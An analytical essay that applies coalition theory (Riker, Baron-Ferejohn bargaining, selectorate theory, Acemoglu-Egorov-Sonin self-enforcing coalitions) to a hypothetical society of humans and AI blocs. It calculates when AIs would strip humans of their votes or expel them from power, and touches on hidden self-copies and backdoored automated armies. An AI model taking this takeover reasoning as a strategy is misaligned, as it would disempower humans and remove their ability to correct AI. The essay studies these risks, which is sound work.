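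Improta finds that minimum winning coalitions account for almost 80% of cabinets in Austria and Germany, but for none in Malta, Spain or Switzerland. Spain had only single-party cabinets up to 2010, according to Lijphart, while Switzerland has a long-standing formula for sharing power among its main parties. Local custom can evidently keep a party in government even when the other parties have a majority without it.

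*Minority Governments, Minimal Winning Coalitions and Surplus Majorities in Parliamentary Systems* (Crombez, 1994) predicts that oversized coalitions form when the largest party is relatively small and far from the political centre. As that party becomes larger and more central, it should be able to govern with a bare majority and eventually with a minority. Crombez finds support for this in eleven parliamentary democracies. By analogy, humans would be more likely to be kept as a surplus partner while no single AI bloc dominated.

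Cabinets are an imperfect test because parties also care about policy, and a party that wants a law passed may welcome allies it doesn't need. Laboratory games come closer to Riker's fixed prize. David Baron and John Ferejohn devised the standard one in 1989. A randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the group votes. The game ends if a majority accepts; otherwise someone makes a new proposal, sometimes for a smaller sum.

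With three players and a sum of money that doesn't shrink, each player can expect a third of it if the game goes to another round. In the usual solution, the proposer therefore offers one other player a third, keeps two-thirds and gives the last player nothing.

In the experiments that Baranski and Morton pooled, 62.1% of proposals included only as many players as were needed to win, where a player offered less than 5% of the money counts as excluded. Players became more likely to make such proposals as they gained experience, and when they could message each other. In the chat records, some players asked the proposer to leave others out.

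Proposers claimed less than the theory predicts. In groups of three experienced players dividing a sum that did not shrink, they claimed an average of 52% without communication and 61% with it, compared with the predicted 67%. Many people also proposed dividing the money among everyone, and the others rarely rejected this.

Fear of revenge may be one reason for restraint. In groups of three, players who had turned down a proposal later offered its author an average of 17% of the money, 15 percentage points less than they offered each other. Riker's argument doesn't account for such grudges, but they matter only if the people who hold them still have a vote.

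Three of the experiments that Baranski and Morton review bear on features of a mixed order:

- Bradfield and Kagel compared individuals with teams that each acted as one player. The teams formed more minimum winning coalitions and claimed more when proposing, which is a bad sign for humans if AI blocs behave like teams.
- Miller, Montero and Vanberg varied what players would get if bargaining broke down. Under majority rule, those with the least to fall back on were more often in the winning coalition, presumably because they would settle for less.
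- Baranski had players produce the money jointly before dividing it. Proportional sharing was then common and the results did not look like the theory's.

The third result suggests that AIs might be less inclined to exclude humans who had helped create the prize. But the players were people, who may feel that contributors deserve a share, and AIs may not share that feeling.

The size of a coalition appears to be easier to predict than its membership. *Experiments in Majoritarian Bargaining* (Diermeier and Morton, 2005) found that, in a version of the game with unequal votes, the Baron-Ferejohn model predicted which partner a proposer would choose hardly better than a coin flip. Three of the five minimum winning coalitions in the first table exclude humans, so even a reliable tendency towards minimum winning coalitions would leave it uncertain whether humans would be included.

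### Why a coalition might keep members it doesn't need

Riker's principle allows for uncertainty, because it refers to the size that members *believe* will ensure victory. If winning takes 51 of 100 votes, a coalition with 52 loses when two of its voters stay at home, so it may want some spare votes. How many it needs depends on how reliably its members vote.

Copies of one AI model might vote alike every time, which would make a bare majority safer than it is for a human party. But they might also change their minds together, and a few spare votes would not make up for losing a whole bloc. Uncertainty would be greater if the AIs ruled by force, because nobody can count military strength the way they count votes. A coalition unsure whether it could win a fight might keep humans who controlled power stations or chip factories.

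Spare members also protect a coalition against threats to leave. In the coalition of P, S and humans, either junior partner can bring down the government by leaving, so each can demand a larger share. If P also brought in R, the coalition would have 73 votes and could survive the departure of any one of S, R or the humans. The six human votes would be part of that protection, because without them the coalition would have 67 votes, and R's departure would leave it with 46, too few to govern.

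This insurance sharply reduces P's share, from 65% to 47% under Gamson's rule. Suppose that P gets nothing if its coalition collapses, that at most one partner ever leaves, and that shares don't change when one does. P would then prefer the larger coalition only if it thought the smaller one had at least a 29% chance of losing a partner. AIs that could reliably commit to an agreement would seldom face such a risk from each other. If P had 39 votes and humans had 1, a coalition of P, R and S could lose R or S and still win without the humans.

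*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) gives a different reason: a large coalition can be cheaper than a small one. In its model, two rivals buy votes in turn, and the losing side always has a last chance to attack the other's majority.

Suppose five equal blocs don't care whether a law passes. One buyer wants it passed, and a rival would pay up to 30 units to stop it. If the buyer pays only three blocs, the rival can block the law by winning over one of them, so each must get 30, for a total of 90. If the buyer pays four, the rival has to win over two, so 15 each is enough, for a total of 60. If the buyer pays all five, the rival has to win over three, so 10 each is enough, for a total of 50.

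If one of the blocs is human, humans get paid for a vote that the majority could have done without, provided they don't dislike the law too much. If humans needed an extra 15 units to make up for the law's harm to them, buying all five blocs would cost 65, so the buyer would buy only the other four, for 60.

The example makes the scope of the result look clearer than it is. In *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, Banks (2000) worked out when the cheapest coalition is a bare majority and when it is everyone, and found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for a bare majority. Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000) and showed that their condition does hold if the winning buyer doesn't have to bribe every member of her coalition.

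For AIs, this reason applies only while a rival can make a counter-offer. Without a rival, a buyer could pay three indifferent blocs almost nothing and ignore the other two. Rivalry between AI developers, or between states that each controlled some of the AIs, could keep human votes valuable for a long time, but a single dominant AI bloc could make them worthless.

Even without a rival, a buyer may save money by bribing more people than she needs. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* gives the example of a three-member committee whose members may each lose up to 1 unit if a proposal passes. If the buyer bribes two members, each knows that the proposal fails without them, so she must pay each of them 1, or 2 in total, to be certain of success. If she bribes all three, no member can be sure of being decisive, so refusing the bribe may not stop the proposal. She then needs to pay each member only slightly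 more than 8/27 of a unit, or about 0.89 in total.

This trick relies on each member deciding alone. If the three were copies of one model that could agree to refuse together, they would know that their joint decision settled the outcome, and they could hold out for a better price. Humans who voted separately could not do this, so a buyer might include them in a large coalition and pay them very little.

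## What happens when AIs join the pool of possible supporters

In the games described so far, no one is in charge and the winners divide the prize among themselves. But most governments have a leader who stays in office by keeping a group of supporters satisfied. How much these supporters can demand depends partly on how easily the leader or a rival could replace them. AIs could add a very large number of possible replacements.

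The standard account of this relationship is **selectorate theory**, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). It divides a society into nested groups. N is the number of residents, S the number in the selectorate, and W the number of supporters the leader needs to stay in power. In the small republic described earlier, N is 130, S is 100 and W is 51.

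The leader wants above all to stay in office, and after that to keep as much revenue as possible for her own use. She can reward supporters with **private goods**, such as cash or government contracts, which only members of the winning coalition receive, or with **public goods**, such as roads and courts, which benefit everyone. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, write her budget as

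R + Nrφ(g) ≥ pg + Wz.

The left side is revenue. R is income that doesn't depend on residents' work, such as oil money or foreign aid. The rest is tax, which the government collects at rate r from N residents who each produce φ(g). Their output rises with the amount of public goods, g, because healthy and educated people produce more. The right side is spending. Each unit of public goods costs p no matter how many people benefit, while each of the W supporters needs a separate payment of z. Private goods are therefore a cheap way to satisfy a coalition only when it is small.

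### Why replaceable supporters are cheap

In the model, a rival can bring down the leader by winning over a single member of her coalition. He can offer that member a generous first year, because he is willing to spend all the revenue, but he can't credibly promise anything after that. Once in office, he will choose the W supporters he likes best, and nobody knows who they will be. If everyone in the selectorate is equally likely to be chosen, the defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S. The current leader has already revealed her favourites, so her supporters expect to keep their places.

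They stay loyal if

v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)] (1 − W/S) u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ).

Here v and u are the benefits a supporter gets from public and private goods, δ is the weight she gives to next year's benefits relative to this year's, and ĝ and ẑ are the rival's best first-year offer. The long term on the left is the value of the private goods she can expect to lose in later years by defecting. Later public goods do not appear because she would get them under either ruler.

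When W/S is small, a supporter who defects to a rival will probably lose her private goods permanently, so the leader can keep her loyal for much less than the rival offers. When W/S is close to 1, supporters have little to fear from a change of leader, so the leader has to spend almost everything to match the rival's offer.

### Nine hundred AIs and a hundred humans

Suppose a leader rules 100 humans and needs the support of all 20 members of a council, whom she may choose from the whole population. If 900 AIs then become eligible, W stays at 20 while S rises from 100 to 1,000, so W/S falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

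If the leader instead needs a majority of the population, W rises with S, from 51 to 501, and W/S hardly changes.

We can calculate the effect on her budget using the square-root payoffs from Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's examples, which make each extra unit of a good worth less than the last. We also assume that revenue is fixed, δ is 0.5, and p is 100, so a unit of public goods costs as much as giving 100 people a unit of private goods each. The share of revenue the leader has to spend is then (W + p)/(W + pk²), where k = 2 − W/S.

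| Who decides | W | S | Revenue she must spend | Part of spending that goes to public goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, humans only | 20 | 100 | 35% | 6% |
| Council, with AIs | 20 | 1,000 | 29% | 5% |
| Majority, humans only | 51 | 100 | 55% | 19% |
| Majority, with AIs | 501 | 1,000 | 83% | 69% |

The tenfold fall in W/S has a fairly small effect on the council. Even before the AIs arrived, a councillor who defected had an 80% chance of losing her place, and raising that to 98% deters her only a little more. AIs would presumably also pay taxes. If they raised revenue by about 21%, human councillors who kept their seats would be as well off as before, and with a larger increase they might welcome the AIs.

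Humans would be worse off after a change of leader. A new leader with no preference between humans and AIs would choose an average of two humans for the 20 seats, and would choose none about 12% of the time. A leader who preferred AIs could easily fill the council with them.

Under majority rule, an unbiased leader would almost certainly include humans in her coalition, about 50 of them on average. But she wouldn't need any, because AIs can form a majority by themselves once there are 101 of them, and here there are 900.

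Selectorate theory suggests that humans outside the coalition would still benefit, because a leader with 501 supporters relies mainly on public goods. However, the model assumes that everyone benefits equally from a public good. Without that assumption, a large winning coalition protects outsiders only as far as they want the same things as its members. Humans and AIs would both value courts that enforce contracts, and perhaps a reliable power supply. But a leader whose supporters were all AIs might spend the rest of her budget on faster data networks and none of it on hospitals. She might even provide a public good for AIs by covering farmland that humans need with solar panels.

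The calculations also treat the 900 AIs as 900 separate supporters, each of which minds losing its place. Copies of one model might not mind if another copy took over and pursued the same aims. Suppose the AIs formed three blocs of 300. Any two would have a majority, but one bloc and all the humans would have only 400 votes, so any successor would need two blocs. A bloc that defected would therefore have at least a two-thirds chance of a place in the next coalition. The leader would have much less hold over the blocs than over individual AIs that could each be replaced by hundreds of others.

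### Who wants a larger or smaller coalition

Leaders want W to be small and S to be large, because they then have few supporters to reward and many people to replace them with. Residents outside the coalition receive only public goods, so they generally want W to be larger.

Coalition members want S to be small, because this makes them harder to replace. A larger W can hurt or help them. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's numerical example, members become worse off as the coalition grows to 377, because they share the private goods with more people. Beyond 377 they gradually become better off, because the shift towards public goods weakens their loyalty and forces the leader to spend more on them.

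Members of a small coalition would therefore support a purge if they knew they would survive it. Usually they don't know, and the loss from being purged is much greater than the gain from surviving, so they generally oppose purges. A leader who wants one has to carry it out before her supporters can react. Saddam Hussein did this on 22 July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq. At a meeting of leading officials, he announced the discovery of a plot, which was probably fictional, and read out the names of 68 alleged conspirators one by one. Guards escorted them out, and those who remained cheered him. Of the 68, 22 were later executed.

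Members of an ordinary coalition resist a purge because they don't know whether they would be removed. If everyone knew that a purge would remove only humans, AI members would not face that uncertainty, though they might still worry about a later purge.

In *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited*, Zeilberger (2024) questions the assumption that members feel safe under the current leader. The supporters of Stalin, Mao and Idi Amin had good reason to feel unsafe. If members are as unsure of their future under the leader as under a rival, the leader loses her advantage and has to match the rival's whole offer. In the formula above, k falls to 1 and she has to spend all her revenue. Zeilberger notes that this gives members a reason to tolerate purges, or even to stir up instability themselves, provided they survive. An AI leader who could prove to its supporters that it would keep them in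 the coalition might win their loyalty while spending much less than a human dictator.

### Whether AI members gain by taking away the human vote

Selectorate theory seems to imply that AI members of a coalition would disagree with their leader about whether humans should have a vote. The AI members would want humans out of the selectorate, because this leaves fewer possible replacements for them. A leader, including an AI leader, would want to keep humans in so that there are more possible replacements.

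The next table tests this with the same payoffs as before. It assumes that taking away humans' vote leaves revenue unchanged, so it ignores any property AIs might seize and any output they might lose. Under majority rule, the number of votes needed to win falls from 51 to 31 in the smaller society and from 501 to 451 in the larger one when humans lose the vote.

| Society and rule | Revenue the leader must spend, before and after | Change in payoff for an AI who stays in the coalition |
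|---|---|---|
| 60 AIs and 40 humans, council of 20 | 35% to 40% | +8% |
| 900 AIs and 100 humans, council of 20 | 29.1% to 29.2% | +0.1% |
| 60 AIs and 40 humans, majority | 55% to 52% | +17% |
| 900 AIs and 100 humans, majority | 83% to 82% | +0.1% |

Under the council, removing the human vote creates the expected conflict, because AI councillors gain at the leader's expense, though the amounts are trivial once humans are a tenth of the population. Under majority rule, the leader gains too, because she needs fewer supporters. Nobody in power would then have a reason to defend the human vote, except AI members who feared being dropped when the coalition shrank.

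These figures suggest that the temptation to exclude humans is strongest while they are a large minority. Excluding 40 humans from a pool of 100 voters would be worth it to the coalition for the larger shares alone. If 100 of 1,000 voters were human, the gain in shares would hardly justify excluding them, and the case would have to rest on what human votes protect, such as property or the power to correct AIs. The numbers depend on the payoffs chosen, but the pattern makes sense because removing a small fraction of the selectorate changes little for those who remain.

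A leader might also have reason to keep humans if every likely rival would favour AIs. A human supporter could then expect no lasting place under a rival, while an AI in the society of 1,000 would have a 501 in 900 chance of one under majority rule. The human would have more to lose by defecting and would stay loyal for about half the private goods an AI would require. But rivals would notice that humans would accept less and try to recruit them. Humans would then have less to fear from a change of leader and would ask for more.

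### Human rulers who need fewer humans

AIs might also affect a winning coalition without joining it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need people to run the state and put down uprisings, and that these people can abandon them. An army of drones and robots designed to follow orders, or an automated civil service, would remove this constraint. A ruler could then depend on a much smaller coalition. She could also hold power for longer by storing a copy of a perfectly loyal model and repeatedly replacing her AI workforce with fresh copies.

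In selectorate theory, this means W falls while S stays the same. If automation reduced the council from 20 members to 5 in the society of 100 humans, the leader would have to spend 27% of revenue instead of 35%, and public goods would fall from 6% of her spending to just over 1%.

The result would be different if the AIs had aims of their own. A ruler does not have to reward soldiers who will obey any order, but she would have to reward AIs that might refuse or change sides, and she would then have replaced her human supporters with AI ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that someone else might take control of an automated army through a backdoor or a cyberattack. If her AIs refused orders, changed sides or were taken over, a ruler who had dismissed her human soldiers would have few people to call on for help.

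*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument to citizens who were never in the winning coalition. States have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders, so a government that badly harms the population they come from risks losing their loyalty. If AIs did most of this work, governments might have less and less reason to respond to voters, even if elections continued and no AI sought power.

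In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) is more concerned with the humans who own and control AI. He argues that AI and humanoid robots could end elites' dependence on everyone else. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a universal basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and recommends competition policy and changes to political institutions to prevent it. Such an elite's coalition would exclude most humans even if it had no AI allies with political rights.

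Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model includes a revolutionary who tries to recruit the population. Public goods such as a free press and freedom of assembly make people more satisfied, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. A leader who fears revolution may provide more of them to reduce discontent, or fewer to prevent people from organising. In the numerical example, she prefers to cut them if her coalition has 494 members or fewer, and to expand them if it is larger.

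A ruler whose revenue requires little work from citizens has more reason to cut public goods, because the cuts lower citizens' output without lowering that revenue. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that, under revolutionary pressure, governments with such revenue reduced public goods and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while those without it increased public goods and democratised. Profits from industries run entirely by AI would, like oil revenue, require little work from citizens. If AIs needed schools, free communication or reliable courts to be productive, a ruler would still have a reason to provide these, though perhaps only to AIs.

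In a 2022 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe a related prediction that leaders who mainly fear a popular uprising enlarge their coalition, while those who mainly fear a coup shrink it. Automated police and surveillance would make an uprising less likely to succeed, so if this prediction is right, leaders would have one less reason to bring more people in.

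### How well the theory fits the evidence

The original book tested selectorate theory on a wide range of national statistics and reported large effects. It claimed that moving from the smallest winning coalitions to the largest added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy and cut adult illiteracy by 20% to 40%. Coalition size also seemed to predict policy better than democracy did.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that many of these results came from a statistical mistake. Countries with large winning coalitions are mostly democracies, so it is hard to separate the effects of coalition size and democracy. An ordinary regression that includes both attributes the variation they share to neither. The book's regressions replaced each country's democracy score with the part that coalition size and selectorate size could not predict. This attributed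 all the shared variation to coalition size, exactly as if democracy had been left out.

When Clarke and Stone restored the actual democracy scores and the actual values of other variables treated the same way, 33 of the 70 results they rechecked failed. Twenty-eight were no longer statistically significant, and five were significant in the opposite direction. Larger coalitions, for example, were now associated with lower government spending. The claimed effect on life expectancy had been more than four times too large, and the claimed effect on illiteracy about three times too large. A few results became stronger, including those for trade and measles immunisation. With a different measure of W/S, Clarke and Stone found two results that supported the theory, ten that contradicted it and 17 that were not significant.

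This weakens the theory's reassuring claim that leaders with large coalitions look after everyone. The original tests of the prediction about replaceable supporters could not separate the effect of a larger selectorate from the effect of a smaller coalition, because W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99 in the data. Adding 900 AIs to the pool from which a leader picks 20 councillors increases S without changing W, so the book's statistics provide almost no evidence about what would happen.

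*Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), a reply by the theory's creators in the same journal issue, set out to separate the effects of W from those of other elements of democracy. They have also replaced their measure of coalition size, which could take only five values. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2022) builds the new measure from V-Dem, a large dataset on political institutions, and compares it with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. Such a comparison can identify the best predictor of policy, but that predictor may still succeed because it captures some other feature of democracy.

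Other critics doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition are well defined in dictatorships. In *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015), Gallagher and Hanson question whether institutional rules determine them at all. The same problem would arise in a society of humans and AIs if the constitution required 501 votes but the leader could not stay in power without the AIs that ran the power grid.

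Jessica Weeks, in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), disputes the assumption that a dictator's close supporters lose their positions when he does. Many have power of their own, through seniority or competence, and would be useful to his successor. Any successor would also need AIs that ran the grid, so their chance of a place in the next coalition would be close to 1 even if there were a thousand candidates for every seat. A leader therefore could not keep them loyal with small rewards by threatening to replace them.

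## Whether a coalition without humans can hold together

In the small republic described earlier, Riker's principle predicts that models A and B will leave the humans out. But if A and B permanently took away the human vote, A's 35 votes would outweigh B's 25, and A could then take away B's vote too. If B foresees this, it will refuse to join A, and humans will keep their vote even if neither AI cares about them or needs their work.

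In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006, revised in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*), the economists Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin turned this kind of reasoning into a general rule for who ends up in power. They call a coalition **self-enforcing** if no group within it is both able and willing to throw out the rest. To rule without humans, AIs therefore need both the strength to exclude them and a coalition that is self-enforcing once the humans are gone.

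### The rule for finding the ruling coalition

In the model, each member has a fixed amount of power, which could be votes, soldiers or anything else that adds up. The members compete for a fixed prize. They cannot make binding agreements, so nobody can rely on a promise about how the winners will share it. The coalition that ends up ruling divides the prize among its members in proportion to their power, as under Gamson's rule.

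In each round of the game, a randomly chosen member proposes a coalition, which may include everyone still in the game, and its proposed members vote on it. If those who vote yes hold more than half of the remaining power, the coalition permanently excludes everyone else. The survivors lose a tiny amount of their payoff and may then start another round. The game ends when they agree to stay as they are or run out of proposals.

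To find the outcome, we start with the smallest groups and work up. A single member is self-enforcing, since there is nobody else to throw out. For a larger group X, we list every smaller group inside it that has more than half of X's power and is itself self-enforcing. If there are none, X is self-enforcing and everyone stays. Otherwise, the listed group with the least power takes over. In symbols, γ(Z) is the total power of a group Z, and φ(X) is the coalition that ends up ruling if the game starts with X. Then

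φ(X) = the group in M(X) with the least power, or X itself if M(X) is empty,

where M(X) = {Z ⊂ X, Z ≠ X : γ(Z) > γ(X)/2 and φ(Z) = Z}.

The lightest group wins because any two groups with a majority have at least one member in common. Neither group can win without the members they share, and those members prefer the lighter group because it gives them a larger share of the prize. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that players who look ahead will reach this group after at most one round of expulsions. Only one group can result as long as no two groups have exactly the same power.

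### Why pairs fail and threes can last

Two members with unequal power cannot form a lasting coalition, because the stronger one can throw out the weaker and keep everything. A coalition of three can last if no member is stronger than the other two combined.

Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The members with 3 and 4 form the smallest majority, with 7 of the 12 units, so they could expel the member with 5. But the member with 4 would then expel the member with 3, so the member with 3 would refuse. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason, so all three stay.

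If a member with power 10 joins, it will be stronger than any two of the others combined, so it would soon rule alone in any coalition of three that included it. The original three have a combined power of 12 and can last without the new member, so they throw it out.

If four members have powers of 2, 4, 7 and 10, the weakest is excluded. A coalition of three cannot last if one member has more power than the other two combined. This rules out every coalition of three that includes the weakest member, because 7 is more than 2 + 4, and 10 is more than either 2 + 4 or 2 + 7. The members with 4, 7 and 10 can last together, because 10 is less than 4 + 7.

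The weakest member stays in the first case and is excluded in the second because the gaps in power between the other members are different. Two unequal members are safe with each other only if a third has enough power to make up the difference between them. In the first case, the members with 4 and 5 differ by 1, so a partner with 3 is strong enough. In the second, the members with 4, 7 and 10 differ from each other by at least 3, so a partner with 2 is too weak to make any pair of them safe.

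A member can also lose its place by gaining power. In another of Acemoglu and colleagues' examples, five members have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21, and those with 2, 20 and 21 form the ruling coalition. If the strongest member's power rises from 21 to 40, the members with 10, 15 and 20 take over and exclude it.

### Humans among three AI blocs

Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss AI, but we can apply their rule to a society of humans and AIs, using invented numbers. Suppose there are three AI blocs, J with power 60, K with 50 and L with 45, and humans act together as a fourth bloc with 12. The total is 167, so a coalition needs more than 83.5 to win. No bloc has that much alone, and no pair would last. Any three blocs have a majority, and a coalition of three would last if its strongest member had less power than the other two combined. The table applies this test to each coalition of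 three, first with human power at 12 and then at 4.

| Coalition | Humans have 12 | Humans have 4 |
|---|---|---|
| J, K, L | 60 against 95: lasts | 60 against 95: lasts |
| J, K, humans | 60 against 62: lasts | 60 against 54: fails |
| J, L, humans | 60 against 57: fails | 60 against 49: fails |
| K, L, humans | 50 against 57: lasts | 50 against 49: fails |

If humans have 12 units, three of these coalitions would last. The one with the fewest total units is K, L and humans, so they take over and exclude J, the strongest AI. K would get 47% of the prize and L 42%, compared with 32% and 29% if they ruled with J. The four blocs cannot all stay together, because a smaller majority among them would last without the others.

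If humans have 4 units, the three AIs, J, K and L, would throw them out and rule together, because no other coalition would last. K would still like to replace J with humans, but L would refuse, because K would then have 50 units against its partners' combined 49 and could throw out both.

In this example, humans stay only if their power exceeds 5 units, the gap between K and L, the two AI blocs closest in power. Too much power could also get humans excluded. If they had more than 60 units, they would be the strongest bloc, and J, K and L would combine against them. Humans would then be secure only with more than 155 units, enough to rule alone.

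Suppose that J and K are the only AI blocs. If humans have 12 units, the total is 122, and J's 60 is just short of a majority. No pair would last, so all three stay. If humans had fewer than 10 units, J would have a majority and would throw out both K and the humans. K would therefore have a selfish reason to protect the humans' position. The same is true of B in the small republic, where A could rule alone if humans had fewer than 10 votes.

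### As human power shrinks

Suppose the four blocs in the first example met later, after J, K and L had each doubled in power while humans still had 12 units. The gap between K and L would be 10, and humans would stay. After another doubling, the gap would be 20 and the AIs would exclude humans. Humans would then hold only 2% of all power, down from 7% in the first example, though the AIs would be no more hostile and their strength relative to each other would be the same.

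Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that adding a sufficiently weak group does not change who rules, whatever the powers of the existing members. The AIs' fear of one another therefore cannot protect humans whose power has become negligible. If the AIs can form a self-enforcing coalition by themselves, they will. Otherwise, the self-enforcing majority among them with the least total power will exclude the other AIs as well as the humans.

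How much power humans need depends on how evenly matched the AIs are. If all members have nearly equal power and decisions require a majority, a coalition is self-enforcing only if its size is one less than a power of two, such as 1, 3, 7 or 15. Among four, five or six members, some group of three has a majority and can last without the rest. Among seven, no three have a majority, and groups of four, five or six would not last, so all seven stay. Among eight to fourteen, some group of seven can take over.

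This result requires the members' powers to be similar enough that a larger group always outweighs a smaller one. This holds whenever their percentage differences from some common level add up to less than 100%. With seven members, that means an average difference below about 14%.

A human bloc about as strong as each AI bloc would therefore stay if there were two or six AI blocs, since that makes three or seven members in total. With three or seven AI blocs, only the strongest member would be excluded, because the lasting coalition with the least combined power takes over.

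Humans can sometimes be the seventh member of a stable coalition even with much less power than the others. Suppose six AI blocs have powers of 100, 101, 102, 103, 104 and 105. Without humans, a group of three would have a majority and throw out the other three. If humans have 10 units, or 1.6% of the total power, the three strongest AIs have 312 units against 313 for everyone else, so all seven stay. If humans had only 8 units, the three strongest AIs would have 312 against 311, and would throw out the humans and the three weaker AIs.

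Small differences between AIs could thus keep a weak human bloc in the order, but its place would not be very secure. In the last example, the humans would lose their place if the strongest AI gained two units.

### The Politburo and other regimes

Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the model with Stalin's Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Soviet Communist Party. They imagine five members with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20. The strongest member falls just short of a majority. The other four could remove him with their combined power of 22, but the member with 10 refuses because the remaining three could then remove him with their combined 12. Any other majority would include the strongest member and leave him strong enough to rule alone, so all five stay.

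The death of one member can destroy this balance. If any of the four weaker members dies, the strongest has a majority and can throw out the rest. If the strongest dies, the three weakest throw out the member with 10. Acemoglu and colleagues compare this to the fall of Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief, who seemed the most powerful man in the country after Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues had him arrested in June, and he was dead by the end of the year.

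This shows that the model can fit a famous case, but it is a weak test because the powers are invented and the outcome was already known. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers broader evidence that rulers have to fear their own side, citing Milan Svolik's estimate that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. But coups would be common under many theories, including ones in which nobody looks ahead.

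One such theory might predict that the expulsions never stop. In a paper on military juntas, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote the economist Gordon Tullock, who expected a junta to shrink towards one-man rule as its members plotted against each other. In their own model, the shrinking stops once the coalition is self-enforcing. Newson and Trebbi, whom Egorov and Sonin cite, find that in many undemocratic regimes several factions share power because none can defeat the others, which is closer to the model's prediction. This supports the idea that a coalition of rivals can last, but it doesn't show whether the rule picks the right members.

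Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that under majority rule, a self-enforcing coalition always stops being self-enforcing if one member is added or removed. In the coalition of K, L and humans, humans therefore depend on both AIs. If L's developer went bankrupt and shut it down, humans might welcome the loss of a powerful AI, but L would no longer restrain K, which could rule alone with 50 units against the humans' 12.

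### Where the assumptions could fail

None of this protects humans unless the weaker AIs look ahead. If B in the small republic thought only about this year's prize, it would join A, and both B and the humans would lose their places. Capable AIs would presumably see the danger, though they might misjudge how strong the others were.

**Losses from expulsion.** In the model, the prize is fixed and throwing members out causes almost no loss to the rest. The model therefore omits what humans produce and the damage they could do. Including these would help weak humans. If humans have 4 units in the example with J, K and L, throwing them out raises each AI's share by only 2.6%. If expelling them also shrank the prize by more than 2.5%, every AI would be worse off. Humans weak enough to throw out take only a small share of the prize, so even modest leverage could save them.

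The damage from conflict between AIs has the opposite effect. If J and K ruled without humans, J would get 55% of the prize. J could attack K to take the rest, but if the fight destroyed more than 45% of the prize, J would do better to leave K alone. K could then safely join J in excluding the humans. AIs that could devastate each other might therefore be able to form a coalition that AIs with less destructive weapons could not.

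The argument assumes that expulsion is permanent. K is afraid to join J against the humans because J could then throw K out for good. If J could only outvote K for a year, K might help J take the humans' share now and side with the humans next year. AIs may be harder to remove permanently than generals, since a bloc might leave hidden copies of itself that could start again. The same economists later studied political rights that rulers can restore as well as remove. The present model also gives everyone outside the ruling coalition the same minimum, so it doesn't distinguish between humans losing only their political power and losing the law's protection as well.

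Acemoglu and colleagues show that sufficiently small changes in power do not affect who rules, but the power of AI blocs could change a great deal. The coalition of K, L and humans lasts only while K has less than 57 units. If K grew by 15%, it could throw out both partners. L might expect this and prefer to rule with J and K, because J would keep K in check. Humans could therefore lose their place while they and L together were still stronger than K, if L expected humans to become too weak later.

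Changes in power could also work in humans' favour. The 2006 paper leaves random changes to future research, but suggests that a coalition might guard against them by including members it does not otherwise need. K and L might value a human bloc for this reason, provided its power did not depend on the same chips and data centres as theirs.

AIs could also change their power deliberately. J, which has 60 units and faces expulsion, could destroy enough machines to leave itself with 44. K would then be the strongest bloc, and J, L and humans would expel K. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that members may want to give up their guns so that others will accept them as partners. But the others would have to be sure that J had really destroyed the machines and could not quickly rebuild them.

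A transfer of power would be worse for humans. If there were only two AI blocs, J could give K 5 units of power, leaving each with 55. Neither could then throw out the other, but together they could throw out the humans, who have 12. J's share would rise from 49% to 50%, and K's from 41% to 50%. Their power would have to stay exactly equal, which seems unlikely for rival armies but might be possible for AIs that could inspect and divide each other's computing resources. A binding agreement would also keep the two blocs together, even if their power were unequal.

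Acemoglu and colleagues prove a related result for coalitions of at least three. If everyone would otherwise stay, the members of the majority with the least total power can redistribute power among themselves so that their coalition lasts without the others and each of them gains. In the Politburo example, the four weaker members could do this and then expel the strongest.

The model treats a group as one member if it has clear preferences and can act together. Copies of one AI model with the same aims plausibly meet this condition, but such a group could also divide. If J split into independent blocs of 32 and 28 units, the lightest lasting coalition would be L and those two blocs, with a total of 105 units, and it would exclude K and the humans. This requires the two blocs to become real rivals. If they might reunite, L would refuse to join them, because their combined 60 units would exceed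 its 45.

If each copy of an AI had its own vote, any AI bloc that could copy itself quickly might reach a majority before the others could combine against it. Salib and Goldstein's proposed limits on self-copying would therefore protect weaker AIs as well as humans.

Humans might not remain one bloc either. If the 12 units in the example were split between two human groups, one with 8 and the other with 4, K and L would keep the larger group and exclude the smaller one along with J. The larger group would agree, because its 8 units would be enough to keep K and L safe from each other.

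## Whether excluding humans makes AIs fear they are next

A weak AI may protect humans because it needs their power to counter a stronger AI, but it loses this reason once human power is negligible. *The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that humans could be safe even then, because AIs that seized human property would make their own property less secure. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, defended this view against Daniel Filan's questions in the podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026).

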